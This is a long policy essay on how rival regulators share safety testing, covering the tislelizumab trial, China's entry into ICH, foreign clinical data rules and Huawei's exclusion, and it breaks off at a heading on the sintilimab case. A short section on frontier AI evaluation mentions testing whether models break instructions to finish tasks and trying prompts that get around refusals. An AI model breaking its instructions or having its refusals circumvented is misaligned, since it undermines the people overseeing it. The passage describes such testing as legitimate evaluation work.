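# How rival regulatory systems came to share safety tests, and whether frontier AI evaluation can follow

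## What it means for rival states to share a safety test

Governments require tests before they allow a new drug, airliner, reactor or mobile network into use. These products cross borders, but each government can approve them only for its own territory, so regulators have spent decades working out how much of one another's testing they can use. Some of the resulting arrangements include states that compete or openly distrust each other, and China takes part in many of them. How much the parties share varies widely, with a cancer drug near one end of the range and a brand of telecom equipment near the other.

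Tislelizumab is an antibody drug that helps the immune system attack tumours. Its developer, BeiGene (now BeOne Medicines), started in Beijing. The company ran one large trial, RATIONALE-306, of the drug as a first-line treatment for advanced cancer of the oesophagus. *Tislelizumab plus chemotherapy for advanced or metastatic esophageal squamous-cell carcinoma* (Tougeron, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Investigators in several regions randomly assigned 649 patients to chemotherapy plus either the drug or a placebo, and compared how long they lived. The United States, the European Union, Switzerland, Japan and China have since approved the drug for this use.

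During the 2010s, British evaluators examined code and hardware from Huawei, the Chinese network equipment manufacturer, at a dedicated centre in Oxfordshire. The UK's signals intelligence agency oversaw the work. In 2020 the government still ordered Huawei's equipment removed from the country's 5G networks.

### Three levels of convergence

*Harmonization* means making the technical requirements of two or more regulators the same or compatible. Two countries with identical requirements can still refuse to trust each other's results, so each regulator also has to decide how much to rely on the other's work. There are three levels of reliance.

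With a *common method*, both sides test in the same way, but each does its own testing. The *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026), a manual from IMDRF, the international forum of medical device regulators, gives the example of regulators using the same standards from ISO, the main international standards organisation. IMDRF uses "convergence" only for this gradual alignment of requirements. A wider sense of "convergence" that also covers data and verdicts is more useful for comparing drugs with aircraft.

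With *accepted data*, one side uses test results produced under the other's jurisdiction but reaches its own decision. Tislelizumab is an example, and it shows how much a regulator can depend on foreign data. *First-line tislelizumab plus chemotherapy versus placebo plus chemotherapy in adults* (Ogata, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 66 of the 649 patients were in Japan. Among those 66, the hazard ratio for death (roughly, the death rate on the drug divided by the rate on placebo) was 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 1.30, which is wide enough to include no benefit. For the whole trial, at the same follow-up, the ratio was 0.70, with an interval from 0.59 to 0.83. A Japanese regulator who looked only at Japanese patients would have had very little evidence. Europe depended on foreign data at least as much, since 78.2% of the patients whose tumours met the criterion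 that the EU later set had enrolled in Asia.

With an *accepted verdict*, one side treats the other's approval or certificate as wholly or largely sufficient. IMDRF's example is Australia and the United Kingdom, whose device regulators can accept each other's decisions with little or no review. This is *mutual recognition*, a formal agreement under which each side accepts the other's verdicts. It is slow to set up because the two systems normally have to assess each other and establish that they are equivalent before recognition begins, according to *Good reliance practices in regulatory decision-making for medical products* (2020), a consultation draft from the World Health Organization.

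Much of what regulators do in practice falls between accepting another regulator's data and accepting its verdict. In this middle ground, called *reliance*, a regulator gives weight to another's assessment but keeps the decision. Singapore uses reliance for medical devices. A manufacturer submits a summary of the technical file and proof of approval from a regulator that Singapore trusts, and the Singaporean authority does a shortened review. It can still ask for more information or refuse approval. *Harmonizing health* (Dangy-Caye, Mousset and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this abridged review from a verification review, in which the regulator does little more than confirm that the product meets set criteria on the basis of approvals elsewhere. A verification review is hard to distinguish from accepting the other regulator's verdict, even if the law leaves the decision with the regulator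 doing the review.

### Why a country can stop at any level

The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* sets the general trade rules on this subject. It uses the term *conformity assessment* for testing, inspection, certification and any other procedure for determining whether a product meets a requirement. The agreement's duties get weaker as the level rises.

The language on common methods is fairly firm. Members "shall use" relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, except where those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate, for instance because of climate or geography. Members must accept foreign test results "whenever possible", provided they are satisfied that the other country's procedures give equivalent assurance. This proviso weakens that duty considerably, because the importing country judges whether the assurance is equivalent.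 It may ask for proof that the foreign laboratories are competent and will stay competent, and it may accept results only from laboratories that the exporting government has designated. Members have no duty to conclude mutual recognition agreements, though the text encourages them to be willing to negotiate.

The agreement treats national security as a legitimate objective for a technical regulation and as a permitted reason for departing from international guides on conformity assessment. Its chapter on information also does not require a member to hand over anything whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. Between rivals, one government may therefore withhold exactly the information the other needs before it can be satisfied.

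Many reasons for stopping have nothing to do with security. The WHO draft mentions differences in climate that affect how long a medicine keeps, other common illnesses in the population, and the drugs that patients already take. Pride and legal habit matter too. APACMed (2026), the trade association for medical technology companies in the Asia-Pacific, lists as one obstacle governments' fear that reliance will dilute their authority to decide, even though reliance schemes explicitly leave final responsibility with the national regulator. APACMed's members profit from faster approvals, so it has a motive to treat the fear as a misunderstanding, but the fear isn't entirely mistaken. A regulator that stops doing its own assessments for long enough may lose the staff who could find grounds to disagree, even if it keeps the right to do so. This is presumably why the WHO draft tells relying authorities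 to maintain their own expertise.

### The parts of a safety test

A safety test has six parts. The requirement states what the maker must show, and the procedure sets out how to test it. The laboratory is whoever carries out the procedure, wherever they do it. The record is the raw results and the documentation linking them to the test. The threshold separates passing results from failing ones. The decision is what the state does in response to the result. Countries can share some of these parts and keep others separate, and RATIONALE-306 is a good example of where the parts can be separated.

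The regulators shared both the requirement and the procedure. ICH, the council in which drug regulators and the industry agree on technical guidelines, published *General Principles for Planning and Design of Multi-Regional Clinical Trials* (E17) in 2017. E17 has no force until regulators adopt it, and its cover page only recommends that they do. The version from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), *ICH guideline E17 on general principles for planning and design* (2017), took effect in the European Union on 14 June 2018, six months before BeiGene registered its trial. Under E17, a multi-regional trial follows a single protocol everywhere, and the sponsor should plan one main analysis that every regulator concerned can accept. E17 also warns that treatment effects may vary by region because of genetics, diet or local medical practice, and recommends allocating patients so that the analysis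 can detect this. RATIONALE-306 accordingly balanced its two groups within Japan, the rest of Asia and all other regions.

A shared procedure has to specify small details. Doctors decide who should get drugs like tislelizumab partly by measuring a protein called PD-L1 in the tumour, which can be scored by competing methods. Ogata and colleagues compared two of them on the Japanese patients. At a cut-off of 5, the methods agreed on 77% of the samples, and the rest passed under one method but failed under the other. A larger pooled analysis cited by Tougeron and colleagues found high agreement. Comparing two regulators' cut-offs doesn't mean much unless both use the same scoring method.

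Laboratories can serve several countries as well. A central laboratory with sites in Edinburgh and Beijing did some of the tumour scoring for the trial.

Sharing the record is harder, because a regulator that accepts foreign data usually wants to check that the data are true. E17 requires trial sites to be available for inspection by regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already had the results of the tislelizumab (brand name Tevimbra) trial, but it still wanted its own staff to inspect the clinical sites. Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA delays decision on BeiGene Tevimbra as a first-line therapy* (August 2024) reported that the agency had put off its decision on the trial because of a delay in scheduling those inspections.

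The regulators then set different thresholds. According to BeiGene's announcement, the FDA approved the drug for patients whose tumours have a PD-L1 score of at least 1. The EU requires a score of at least 5% on the Tumour Area Positivity (TAP) scale (EMA, 2025), and Swissmedic's *Summary report on authorisation* (2025) gives the same figure for Switzerland. FLCube's *BeiGene’s Tislelizumab Approved in China for First-Line Esophageal Squamous Cell Carcinoma* mentions no cut-off for the Chinese approval.

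This difference affects many patients, since only 358 of the 649 people in the trial, or 55%, had a TAP score of 5% or more. The drug did somewhat better in that group, with a hazard ratio of 0.63 at the three-year follow-up against 0.70 for everyone. A cautious regulator can cite that gap, while a permissive one can cite the 0.70 as a real benefit. The evidence is much weaker for the lowest scores. The Japanese group included only seven patients with a TAP score below 1%, and the confidence interval for their hazard ratio of 4.40 ran from 0.49 to 39.40, too wide to show whether the drug helped or harmed them. Where a regulator sets the cutoff depends on how it weighs a possible benefit against a doubtful one, and another shared trial would not necessarily settle that.

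Each government kept the approval decision for itself throughout. Even within the EU, the decision is separate from the assessment. The European Medicines Agency's scientific committee gives an opinion, and the European Commission then grants or refuses the authorisation. Governments can also agree on a common threshold, as they do in some fields, and still keep the right to refuse approval.

### Divergent systems and rival ones

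American and European regulators set different limits for tislelizumab, and nobody suspected bad motives. Their systems are *divergent*, meaning that the rules differ but there is little hostility, and each side assumes the other is trying to protect patients. Better data, an accreditation certificate or a joint inspection can often narrow such differences.

Systems are *rival* when each side suspects the other's motives. Either side may suspect any part of the test. A strict requirement may be meant to favour domestic manufacturers, a request to visit a laboratory may be cover for espionage, and a spotless record may be forged. Proof of competence, the main assurance a foreign laboratory can offer under WTO rules, gives rivals little reassurance because competence makes an adversary more dangerous.

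Two countries can be rivals in one field and merely divergent in another. In 2019 the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The FDA later approved tislelizumab based on the RATIONALE-306 trial, although one of the researchers who reported it, Xu, works at the Chinese army's general hospital in Beijing. A blocked inspection doesn't prove rivalry either. The FDA had earlier deferred a separate application for tislelizumab because its inspectors could not get into China, and according to BeiGene, the only reason it gave was Covid travel restrictions.

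Some of the contrast between the drug and the network equipment comes from the products themselves. Under the WHO draft, a relying regulator should at least confirm that the product it is reviewing is the same one the other authority assessed. For a medicine, this means comparing details such as composition, strength and manufacturing process, and the result stays valid for a while. Network equipment receives software updates for years after installation, so the check has to be repeated after each update, and the company supplying the updates is the one under suspicion. Huawei's exclusion is therefore weak evidence that rivals can't share tests in general, but better evidence that they can't share tests for products that the maker keeps changing.

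### The bodies involved

Six bodies recur in the cases involving China:

- ICH writes common guidelines for testing drugs.
- WHO, the United Nations health agency, assesses vaccines and the national regulators that oversee them.
- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes nuclear safety standards and organises *peer review missions*, in which foreign experts compare a regulator or plant with those standards and give advice without any power to compel.
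- The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets the minimum standards behind aircraft certificates.
- 3GPP, a partnership of standards organisations from several regions, writes the technical specifications for mobile networks.
- Common Criteria is a shared method for evaluating the security of information technology, with an arrangement among governments for recognising the certificates.

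| Thing tested | Body | Do its rules bind? | China's status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | ICH | Only once a regulator adopts them, which members undertake to do | Member since 2017 |
| Vaccines and their regulators | WHO | No; guidance and voluntary assessment | Member state |
| Nuclear plants and their regulators | IAEA | Safety standards do not bind states; a separate safety convention binds its parties | Member state since 1984 |
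| Aircraft | ICAO | Yes, unless a state gives notice that it differs | Member state |
| Mobile network equipment | 3GPP | No; voluntary specifications | Partner, through a Chinese standards association |
| Security of IT products | Common Criteria | No; the arrangement disclaims legal force | Outside the recognition arrangement |

Very little in the third column forces states to comply. States that follow these rules mostly do so for benefits such as export markets, working phones or a reputation for safe reactors.

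### Frontier AI evaluation

Frontier AI evaluation means testing the most capable general-purpose AI models for dangerous abilities, unsafe behaviour and weak safeguards. Evaluators might give a model problems from weapons biology or computer intrusion, check whether it breaks its instructions when that is the easiest way to finish a task, or try prompts designed to get around its refusals. Developers do much of this testing themselves, and some governments have set up bodies that do it too. The results depend heavily on *elicitation*, the prompting, tools, training and computing effort that the tester uses to bring out what the model can do. A model may fail a task when the tester makes little effort but succeed when the tester tries harder, so a reassuring result is only as reliable as the effort behind it. Frontier AI evaluation has all six parts of a safety test, because somebody has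 to choose which abilities matter, fix the procedure, run it, keep the logs, set the threshold and act on the result. The United States and China both have companies building such models, and each government has reasons to suspect the other's intentions. The older cases may help to show which of these parts, if any, the two countries could share.

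## Writing common requirements: China's entry into the drug harmonization council

Before 1990, a company that wanted to sell the same medicine in Europe, Japan and the United States had to repeat its stability studies, which show how long a drug keeps, to suit each market. In April 1990 the regulators and research-based drug industries of those three markets founded ICH to agree on a single set of technical requirements. Stability data was the most urgent topic, according to ICH's thirtieth-anniversary publication (2021). China joined only in June 2017. By then ICH had finished 57 guidelines, according to *Report on Virtual ICH Inchon Meeting* by Siyuan Zhou (2021), who ran the Chinese regulator's ICH office. China's first task as a member was therefore to adopt rules that other governments had written.

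### How ICH makes a guideline

Any member or observer can propose a topic. The Management Committee, which oversees ICH's operations, recommends some of the proposals to the Assembly, where all members sit, and the Assembly decides each June. A small group then writes a concept paper on the problem, ideally within 60 days, and a business plan that covers costs and benefits. After that, a working group of experts from regulators and industry takes the guideline through five steps:

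1. The experts agree on a technical document, and the topic leads sign it.
2. All members, including industry, seek consensus on the document. The regulators alone then adopt it as a draft guideline.
3. Regulators consult the public in their own countries, and the working group revises the text.
4. The regulators adopt the final guideline.
5. Each regulator puts it into effect at home.

Countries handle the last step differently. In Switzerland a guideline applies as soon as ICH publishes it, according to Swissmedic's *ICH Assembly in Kobe, Japan, 2 to 7 June 2018*. China's regulator translates the English text and issues an announcement with the official Chinese version.

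The guideline on continuous manufacturing, Q13, shows how long the process takes. In continuous manufacturing, a factory feeds in ingredients and takes out product without a break, instead of working in batches. The FDA proposed the topic, and the working group formed in September 2018. Its members expected the work to take three years, but it took four, partly because Covid disrupted their meetings, according to an official's report published by the Taiwan government. The Assembly adopted Q13 on 16 November 2022.

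### Who can block a guideline

Industry has taken part in ICH from the start. The European trade association EFPIA counts more than 60 of its experts in the working groups, including two rapporteurs, who lead the scientific drafting. The global federation IFPMA may appoint only one expert and one alternate to each group and has no vote in the Assembly (IFPMA, 2024).

Companies run most of the tests that the guidelines describe, so their experts know a lot about what is practical. They also pay for those tests, which gives them a reason to argue for fewer. In 2012 the three founding regulators took more control by reserving the chair of each working group for a regulator and giving themselves the power to start a topic without industry's support if they all agreed, as reported in RAPS's *ICH to Minimize Role of Industry in Harmonization*.

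A larger reform followed on 23 October 2015, when ICH became a non-profit association under Swiss law. ICH wanted to separate the regulators' decisions from industry's more clearly, depend less on industry's money and admit other regulators and global industry associations, according to *ICH Reform* (2016) by Lindström-Gommers, who chaired the new Assembly. ICH had 8 members in 2015. By November 2025 it had 25, plus 41 observers, according to RQA's *International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) Assembly Welcomes New Members and Observers* (2025).

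Under the reformed rules, the Assembly decides by consensus and votes only when consensus fails. Only regulators vote on choosing topics and adopting guidelines, so industry can argue and delay, especially during the second step, but it can't stop a guideline the regulators want. No single regulator has a formal veto either.

Objections still matter more than the voting rules suggest. As of 2021, the Assembly had started every topic by consensus, and delegations spent their evenings during ICH meetings settling disputes before they reached ICH's governing bodies. A regulator that dislikes a finished guideline can also delay implementing it or apply it loosely, though one that falls too far behind becomes ineligible for election to the Management Committee.

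### Why China joined

In September 2015 China's drug regulator had 22,000 applications waiting. Su, Liu and colleagues (2022) found in *Trends and Characteristics of New Drug Approvals in China, 2011–2021* that new drugs approved between 2014 and 2016 had spent a median of 31.5 months in review. The imported ones reached China a median of 7.2 years after their first approval elsewhere. Su and colleagues blame the delays on overly strict rules for starting trials, poor communication with applicants and a shortage of trained reviewers.

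The State Council, China's cabinet, ordered a reform in August 2015. The regulator hired reviewers, created a priority track and made companies re-examine the trial data behind 1,622 applications, partly to root out fraud. It had cleared the backlog by the end of 2017. China joined ICH only six months before that, so membership can't have contributed much. Joining was part of a later stage of the reform, which began in late 2016, when the government shifted its focus from the backlog to the rules and tried to encourage new drugs.

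Chinese companies also wanted ICH's rules because they were starting to develop new drugs and hoped to sell them abroad, which is much easier if one set of studies satisfies several regulators. Jessica Zhou, a consultant at Tigermed, points out in *China Focusing Innovation Through ICH Global Regulatory Vision* that ICH's standard application format let Chinese applicants organise their files as American and European regulators expect. In *China's Evolving Role*, Zhang and Xiao cite two Chinese drugs, zanubrutinib and benvitimod, that won approval in both China and the United States on identical data. Zhang and Xiao work for the Chinese arms of Merck and Eli Lilly, and foreign companies like these also benefit because they can use their existing files in China. The Chinese government could therefore expect support from both domestic exporters and foreign importers. This doesn't prove what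 mattered most to the State Council, but the backlog made some reform unavoidable, and the hope of exports helps explain why that reform followed ICH's rules.

### The conditions of entry

A regulator that wants to join must have attended at least three ICH meetings in the previous two years, supplied experts to working groups, and put three guidelines into effect. After joining, it takes on more obligations in tiers.

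| Tier | Guidelines | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q1 (how long a drug keeps), Q7 (manufacture of active ingredients), E6 (conduct of clinical trials) | Before joining |
| 2 | E2A, E2B and E2D (reporting of side effects), M1 (a shared medical dictionary), M4 (format of applications) | Within five years of joining |
| 3 | All the others | As soon as possible |

These first eight guidelines cover how to make a drug, run a trial, record what happened and lay out the application. None specifies how well a drug has to work, so a new member keeps its own threshold for approval.

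By May 2021 China had implemented all the Tier 1 guidelines and three of the five in Tier 2. It had scheduled the last two, E2D and M1, for 1 July 2022, a month after its fifth anniversary as a member.

In June 2018, only a year after China joined, the Assembly elected it to the Management Committee along with Singapore and South Korea. Up to four regulators can hold elected seats, which have three-year terms. ICH uses these seats to encourage regulators to implement its guidelines. For the 2021 election, an outside assessor had to confirm that a candidate had implemented at least three Tier 2 guidelines and half of those in Tier 3. China had implemented exactly three from Tier 2. It won re-election that June, though only three regulators had applied for the four seats.

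### A seat for Taiwan

The Assembly that elected China to the Management Committee also admitted Taiwan's drug regulator as a full member. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and generally opposes its joining international bodies as a state. ICH lists the regulator as "TFDA, Chinese Taipei", using the name under which Taiwan competes at the Olympics, although the T in TFDA stands for Taiwan. The trade press used the full name, "Taiwan Food and Drug Administration", as in *ICH Advances Guidance, Adds New Members* (Mezher, 2018).

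The compromise covers only the name, and TFDA has the same right as China's regulator to vote in the Assembly and appoint experts. Jessica Zhou reports that by 2021 China had sent experts to every active working group. That would include the one on continuous manufacturing, so officials from Beijing and Taipei probably drafted Q13 together. The two regulators had already met in ICH through the outreach group it set up in 1999 for authorities outside the three founding markets.

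ICH could admit drug agencies from both China and Taiwan because its members are regulators and trade associations. Admitting an agency to a Swiss association doesn't amount to recognising a state, whereas a body made up of states can't avoid the question of recognition so easily. The Assembly normally admits members by consensus, so China probably accepted the arrangement, though its reasons aren't on record. The precedent is fairly narrow. Taiwan's status has no bearing on how long a tablet keeps, so the experts could set the dispute aside, which they couldn't do if it concerned the product being tested.

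### What the surveys measured

ICH distinguishes three stages of compliance. *Implementation* means a regulator declares it has finished adopting a guideline, usually by publishing it. *Adequate implementation* means the regulator made no changes, or only justified ones that don't add to the burden on companies. *Adherence* means it consistently applies the guideline in practice.

ICH commissioned the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science (CIRS), a British research group, to check all three. CIRS asked regulators how far they had got with each guideline, asked drug companies the same about the regulators they deal with, and compared the answers. China took part in all three rounds.

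| Survey | Regulators | Companies | Tier 2 rate | Tier 3 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 15 | 32 | 47% | Not studied |
| 2021 | 10 | 30 | 64% | 70% |
| 2024 | 19 (100% response) | 26 (70% response) | 73% | 79% |

The percentages cover only the newer members, not the founders. Brennan (2019) reports in *ICH Survey Shows Wide Adoption of Guidelines Among Regulators, Industry* that almost every regulator in the first round had implemented the three Tier 1 guidelines. Some had altered them for local use, and all of those regulators considered their changes justified. In the second round, the reasons for slow progress on Tier 2 included conflicts with local rules, too few staff and misunderstanding of the text, according to Eglovitch (2021) in *ICH survey shows strong level of guideline implementation*.

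For the third round, GMP Publishing's *ICH* attributes the rise in the Tier 3 rate from 70% to 79% to Brazil, China and Turkey, which had caught up with the other members. The 79% can't be a simple average of the ten newer members in that survey, because their rates ran from 5% to 95% and three were below 50%, so the average could not exceed 77%. The figure presumably covers only the six members, including China, that CIRS had also surveyed in 2021. It would then be a fair measure of progress over time, but would overstate the rate across the current membership.

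Companies and regulators mostly gave matching answers in every round. This is only slightly reassuring, because regulators need good results to qualify for the Management Committee, and companies may hesitate to criticise an agency that decides on their drugs. The 2021 round also included only companies that develop new drugs, so it left out makers of generic copies.

### Adopted and applied

The number of guidelines China has adopted has risen quickly. It had adopted 59 of 63 by March 2023, according to *Evolving China's Regulatory System in Alignment with ICH* (Tong, Wu and colleagues, 2024), and all 69 by June 2024, according to slides published by EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the drug industry. Zhang and Xiao report that it has now adopted all 71.

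These numbers are believable as a count of official announcements, which is ICH's first stage, but they are little evidence about the third. In the 2024 survey, which counted both implementation and adherence, none of the ten newer members scored above 95% on Tier 3. The older members, the five founding and standing regulators, also fell short. They had implemented between 86% and 100% of a selection of Tier 3 guidelines but adhered to only 28% to 86%. Q13, which the FDA itself proposed, was among the weakest.

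In China, much of the gap comes from older national rules still in force alongside the guidelines. The Chinese Pharmacopoeia, the official book of drug standards, is mandatory, and Tong and colleagues describe several places where its requirements exceeded or differed from ICH's. For example, it generally required a test for abnormal toxicity in vaccines, and it put more weight on testing the finished product than European and American standards do. Makers of biological drugs had to submit three commercial-scale batches to official laboratories before approval, which is expensive for a rare-disease drug. Imported biological drugs were then tested again at the border. ICH warns that adding requirements can significantly undermine a guideline. China planned to bring more of ICH's requirements into the 2025 edition of the pharmacopoeia.

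Chinese officials have been fairly open about the difficulty. Siyuan Zhou called adherence "a very complex topic" that needs case-by-case assessment. In *Clinical Trial Topic* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021), an official from the regulator's review centre said that ability varied widely among China's regulators, companies and trial sites, so they might interpret the same guideline differently. To address this, the regulator ran 54 training sessions between 2018 and 2020, and nearly 16,000 people attended in 2020 alone.

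### Rules written by others

One could object that China's case isn't convergence, since China simply adopted a Western and Japanese rulebook. The numbers largely support this. By June 2021, ICH had completed only 10 new or revised guidelines since China joined, compared with 57 before. The founding and standing members, including the founding trade associations, still supplied 58% of the experts in the working groups that year.

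China has since taken a large part in the work. Between August 2018 and May 2021, 69 experts from its regulator joined a total of 1,026 working-group teleconferences, and Zhang and Xiao count 45 working groups with Chinese participation. Some of these groups were revising guidelines that China had to accept as a new member. Chinese experts joined the group that rewrote E2D, the guideline on reporting side effects after approval, and ICH adopted the revision in November 2025. They also worked on E6(R3), the third version of E6.

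E6 sets out the duties of everyone who runs or oversees a clinical trial. ICH wrote the first version in 1996, when China was not a member. Drafting of the detailed part of the third revision, E6(R3), started with data governance, responsibilities and monitoring. ICH published the final text in January 2025. Less than 15 months later, on 31 March 2026, the text took effect in China under a notice from the country's regulator, according to *China Profile Updated* from ClinRegs, a US government database of clinical trial rules. Freyr's *China adoption of ICH E6(R3) Good Clinical Practice* explains that trials begun in China after that date must comply.

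China helped to write the newer rules, but there is no good evidence that it changed their direction. Neither Siyuan Zhou nor Yang and colleagues credit China with proposing a guideline, leading a working group or changing a particular clause, and officials presenting their own agency's record would probably have mentioned any such contribution.

This may matter less to China than the objection assumes. A Chinese company that wants to sell drugs in the United States must meet the FDA's rules, and a purely Chinese guideline would not help it do that. China also gave up little control over its own market, because it kept its pharmacopoeia, its laboratories and the power to decide on every drug.

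## Accepting test data produced abroad: clinical trials in both directions

China used to require a separate domestic trial before it would approve an imported drug. By the late 2010s, a company could often replace that trial with an international one that included Chinese patients, according to *Bridging the new drug access gap between China and the United States* (Zhu and Chen, 2024). In July 2018, a year after joining ICH, China's regulator published a guideline on when it would accept data from trials abroad. The United States has its own rule for foreign data, which Chinese companies have been testing since about 2019.

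### What China asks of foreign data

The guideline requires the applicant to file all of its overseas trial data, not just a selection. Wong (2018), in *Life Sciences & Healthcare Newsletter*, lists four kinds of data: how the body absorbs the drug, how the drug behaves and acts in the body, whether it works, and what harm it does. If the drug is already on sale somewhere, the applicant also files updated figures on safety and effectiveness.

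The regulator then checks that the data are complete, true, accurate and traceable to the original records. The trials must also comply with ICH's good clinical practice guideline (E6), and their design and statistics must be sound. A company developing a drug in China and abroad at the same time can ask the regulator's review centre about the design before the main trials start.

Next comes the analysis of ethnic sensitivity, which asks whether the drug is likely to behave differently in Chinese patients. The applicant compares Chinese patients with the worldwide population on drug levels in the blood, effectiveness and safety. CMS's *China National Drug Administration issues guiding principles* describes the three possible results:

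| Result | When it applies | What the company does next |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The data are reliable, they support the drug, and no ethnic factor affects safety or effectiveness | Uses the foreign data to seek approval |
| Partly accepted | The data are reliable and support the drug, but ethnic factors leave doubts about Chinese patients | Runs a trial in China aimed at those doubts |
| Rejected | The data have serious flaws, or they don't adequately support the drug | Runs full trials in China |

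The regulator makes an exception for serious diseases, rare diseases and children's medicines where no effective treatment exists. It can conditionally accept data classed as partly accepted and collect the missing evidence after approval.

The guideline did not specify what happens when a drug has never been tested on Chinese patients. A follow-up document, available in English as CCFDIE's *Clinical Technical Requirements for Drugs Marketed Overseas but Not Marketed in China* (2020), covers these drugs. If other research suggests that ethnicity makes no significant difference, China may approve a drug for a serious disease with no good treatment and ask for a trial afterwards. A drug with no clear advantage over existing treatments needs a local trial first, so the amount of Chinese evidence required depends partly on how much China needs the drug. Reviewers may also consult foreign regulators'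 findings on whether the data are genuine, which adds a little reliance on those regulators' judgment to a system otherwise based on accepting foreign data. China still does its own checks where it sees a risk.

### Bridging studies and multi-regional trials

The ethnic analysis follows E5, a 1998 ICH guideline that divides the relevant differences between populations into intrinsic factors, such as genes and body weight, and extrinsic factors, such as diet and medical practice. If these factors might change a drug's effect, the company can run a *bridging study*, a smaller study in the new region that shows whether the foreign results apply there. AgencyIQ's *External groups seek to chart course for global oncology trials* explains that a bridging study may measure only the response to different doses, or may be another clinical trial.

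A bridging study usually comes after the main trials, so patients in the new region wait longer. Multi-regional trials under E17, such as the one for tislelizumab, avoid this wait. E17 also lets sponsors pool countries with similar patients and medical practice into one region, which strongly affects how many local patients each country can reasonably require.

Ethnic differences in how people respond to drugs are real but seem to be getting rarer. *Advancing Wider Implementation of Multi-regional Clinical Trials in East Asia* (Skerritt, Chan and Chakravarty, 2026) cites an analysis of drugs approved by the FDA. Of those approved between 2008 and 2013, 21% showed differences in drug levels or response linked to race, ethnicity or genes, compared with only 10% of those approved between 2014 and 2019. One reason is that more new drugs are antibodies, which the body doesn't break down through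 the liver enzymes that vary most between populations. Two of the three authors work for Eli Lilly, which would save money if regulators asked for fewer local patients, but the figures come from earlier studies by other researchers.

The exceptions can be dangerous. Carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, can cause a life-threatening skin reaction in people with a particular gene variant. About 10–15% of people in southern China and Taiwan carry the variant, but fewer than 1% in Japan and Korea. A trial that treated East Asia as one region and enrolled mostly Japanese patients could easily miss the risk.

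### How many local patients are enough

Japan's regulator issued guidance in 2007 asking trials to include enough Japanese patients to make it likely that their results would agree with the overall results. A common criterion is that the effect in Japanese patients be at least half the overall effect. Trial planners can calculate the chance of meeting it in advance.

Suppose the trial has 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. The true effect must then be 3.24*s*, where *s* is the standard error of the trial's estimate (1.96 to reach significance, plus 1.28 for the 90%). Assume also that the drug works equally well everywhere.

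1. A region with a share *f* of the patients gives a noisier estimate than the whole trial. Its variance is *s*²/*f*, against *s*² for the trial.
2. Let *R* be the region's estimate and *T* the overall one. The region passes if *R* − *T*/2 is at least zero. On average this difference is half the true effect, or 1.62*s*.
3. The variance of the difference is *s*²/*f* + *s*²/4 − Cov(*R*, *T*). The region's patients are part of the trial and contribute a share *f* of *T*, so the covariance is *f* × *s*²/*f* = *s*². The variance is therefore *s*²(1/*f* − 0.75).
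4. Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives the chance of passing: Φ(1.62 / √(1/*f* − 0.75)), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

The same method gives the chance that a region passes even though the drug does nothing there and works as expected everywhere else.

| Region's share of patients | Chance of passing if the drug works equally well there | Chance of passing if it doesn't work there at all |
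|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 36% |
| 10% | 70% | 32% |
| 22% | 80% | 26% |
| 50% | 93% | 23% |

A country that enrolled a tenth of a trial's patients would wrongly see a warning sign in three trials out of ten. It would also pass about a third of the drugs that were useless for its own population. Raising its share of patients to 22% would reduce both error rates slightly.

The tislelizumab trial had almost exactly this problem, since about 10% of its patients were in Japan. The Japanese patients' result was about four-fifths of the full effect on the logarithmic scale used for hazard ratios, so Japan would have passed. But the trial had only 66 Japanese patients, and it would have needed about 143 for an 80% chance of passing.

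The demands also add up. If four countries each insist on 22% of a trial's places, they use up 88%, and a fifth country can't have the same share. Even if the drug works equally well in all four, the chance that the results pass in every one is at most about 40%. Pooling similar countries into one region makes the requirement achievable. A country that insists on local patients delays the drug or makes the trial more expensive, and gets rather weak evidence in return. The demand makes more sense when there is a specific biological reason to expect a difference, and Skerritt and colleagues suggest looking for that in mid-stage trials. They also mention another possible motive, that requiring local patients brings trials, and the spending on them, into the country.

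### Did drugs reach China sooner?

Dangy-Caye and colleagues found the largest measured change, in *submission lag*, the time between a drug's first approval anywhere and the company's application in a given country. Using records from 14 multinational companies for 2004 to 2023, they compared each country's median lag in 2022 with its three-year median before it became involved with ICH. China's lag fell by 622 days, the most of any country in the sample. Brazil's fell by 289 days and Indonesia's by 279, while South Korea's rose by 63%.

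Submission lag excludes the regulator's review time and the drugs that companies never submit. Zhu and Chen measured the wider gap by following the 327 new drugs the FDA approved between 2012 and 2019. By November 2023, China had approved 135 of them (41.3%), a median of 3.5 years after the United States.

China approved 28 of the 31 drugs whose main American trials had included sites in mainland China, but only 76 of the 233 whose trials had no Chinese sites. After adjusting for other factors, including the type of drug and its American approval route, Zhu and Chen found that mainland sites were associated with a rate of approval 5.3 times as high. Sites in Hong Kong or Taiwan had no clear effect.

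The 5.3 figure probably overstates the effect of a Chinese site, because companies tend to put sites in China when they already plan to sell the drug there, and those drugs would have arrived sooner anyway. The review files are better evidence that the policy changed what the regulator accepts. Zhu and Chen found public files for 106 of the approved drugs. China had approved 58 of these on the same main trials as the FDA, and for 27 of the 58, those trials had no Chinese sites.

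*Drug lag and associated factors of orphan drugs approved by the U.S* (Mo, He and colleagues, 2025) is a similar study of 242 drugs for rare diseases that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023. China had approved 49.2% of them by early 2025, with a median delay of 2.75 years. Mo and colleagues also found that the more recently the FDA had approved a drug, the less likely it was to be on sale in China, but their statistical model doesn't allow for the shorter time that newer drugs have had to arrive. Zhu and Chen, who did allow for this, found that the gap was narrowing.

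None of this isolates the effect of ICH membership. China joined in the same year that it began to allow early-stage international trials and decided that a trial could go ahead if the regulator raised no objection within 60 days. Its domestic review reforms were already under way, and the guideline on foreign data followed a year later. Each of these changes would encourage a company to apply sooner, and a three-year median can't separate their effects. South Korea's rising lag suggests involvement with ICH isn't enough by itself. Dangy-Caye and colleagues accept that the same commitment to reform may have led China both to join ICH and to speed up its own procedures.

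### The American rule and the sintilimab case

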